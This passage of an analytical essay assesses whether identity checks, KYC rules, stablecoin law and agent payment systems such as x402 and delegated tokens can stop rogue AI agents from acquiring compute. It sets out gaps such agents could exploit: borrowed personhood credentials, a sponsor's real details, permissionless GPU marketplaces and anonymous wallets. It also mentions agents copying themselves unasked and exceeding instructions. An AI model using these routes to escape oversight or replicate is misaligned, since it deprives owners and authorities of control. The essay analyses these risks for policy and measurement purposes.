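A proof-of-personhood credential shows that its holder is a human who hasn't enrolled before, and the holder can use it without giving a name. World, a company that scans people's irises, issues one. A host that checks passports for KYC knows a customer's name, but can't tell how many accounts that person has with other hosts. Proof of personhood could let a host limit each human to one account without knowing who they are. A thousand copies of an agent would then need a thousand willing people, which is a serious obstacle. But if one of those people lent a credential to a harmful agent, the police would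 have no name to follow up.

Model companies can combine the two approaches. OpenAI's reported plan to let each government ID verify only one organisation every 90 days would both identify a person and limit how many organisations that person could verify. For a scaffold-only population that relies on one company's strongest models, this would be the most demanding check discussed here, but it would not restrict the use of open-weight models.

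### What the law requires

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without issuing a final rule, and AWS still doesn't require an ID document for ordinary sign-up.

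The proposal would have made it harder to use invented identities at American hosts, but it would have done little to stop an agent that used a sponsor's real details or a host with no American connection.

Governments have done more to regulate stablecoins. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, brings stablecoin issuers under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks and requires them to be able to freeze tokens when a court or agency lawfully orders it. It takes effect by 18 January 2027. From July 2027, the European Union will ban crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts. Neither law stops an agent from holding its own wallet and spending USDC without giving a name.

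Rules on companies also affect agents, because Visa and many hosts accept a company in place of a person. Since November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity with the official register, whereas in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report who really owns them. A host can therefore learn more than before about the people involved from a British company number, but may learn very little from an American one.

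### Are the checks eroding?

The case that identity and payment checks are eroding is strongest for small purchases. Buying a few cents' worth of data or computing from an online service used to require an account and usually a card, but x402 requires neither. The Linux Foundation, which now oversees x402, lists AWS, Google, Visa and Mastercard among the 40 members of the x402 Foundation. Their backing makes x402 look less like a fringe project, though membership doesn't mean that AWS will rent servers to anonymous wallets.

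Existing fraud controls may not catch these payments. Hodge points out that they are too small to trigger value limits and too numerous for frequency limits that banks designed for people. No person approves each payment, so the bank has no chance to ask the customer whether it is theirs.

Any check that works by spotting automation could also erode once automation is normal, because it will block many more honest customers. Arkose Labs caught the account sellers of Storm-1152 because their accounts appeared faster than humans could have created them. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of a host's new accounts each day appear at machine speed and 18 of these are abusive. The host can block all 20 and lose only two honest customers. If 200 honest agents then start signing up every day, the same rule would block 202 honest customers to stop the same 18 abusers, and the host would probably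 drop it.

With signed requests, the host could admit agents that have a trusted signature and keep blocking the rest. If hosts start to accept agents before most honest agents carry signatures, they will have to loosen their rules for everyone. If signatures spread first, an unsigned agent will stand out more than it does today.

The case for delegation is strongest for purchases large enough to matter. Visa's token and AP2's mandate both leave better evidence of who authorised what than a card number typed into a form. Stripe's $100 cap limits the damage an agent can do if it exceeds its instructions. For agents like the extra copies Alice never asked for, these systems are an improvement because the bills would reach her sooner and she could cancel one token without cancelling her card.

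But delegation restricts only the agents that use it. An unsponsored agent has no reason to choose a system that requires a cardholder when it can find a permissionless GPU marketplace or a seller that accepts x402. Having an owner also does not guarantee that an agent is supervised, as Tencent's fleet showed.

Present evidence suggests that the checks are mostly shifting rather than disappearing. A few companies that vouch for users are increasingly doing the checks instead of individual sellers, and doing them when a person first authorises an agent instead of at each purchase. Checks have largely disappeared for purchases of a few cents, but agents currently spend very little on these. None of these systems has removed the quota or the review of a first big order for the large GPU machines that an agent carrying its own weights needs. The forecast that checks will erode therefore describes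 small online services well, but the evidence does not yet support it for computing power.

Better data could settle much of this. Cloudflare and Stripe could publish how often and how quickly they suspend accounts opened by agents, compared with accounts opened through the ordinary sign-up page. Faster suspensions and less abuse would support the delegation forecast. The black-market price of a verified account would also be useful evidence. If demand stays about the same, the price should rise if identity checks are getting harder to pass and fall if they are weakening. Investigators could also report how often the name attached to a harmful agent led them to someone who had authorised the agent.

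An experiment would be the most direct way to measure how these checks are changing. Every few months, researchers could give an agent a wallet with $10,000 in honestly obtained funds, but no name, card or phone number, and record the largest machine it can legally rent and how long it keeps it. If that machine grows from a small server to eight GPUs at mainstream hosts, the checks that limit anonymous agents' access to large machines are weakening. If the agent can still rent large machines only from a few specialist sellers, while agents with named owners can rent them everywhere, delegation by named owners is prevailing over anonymous access.
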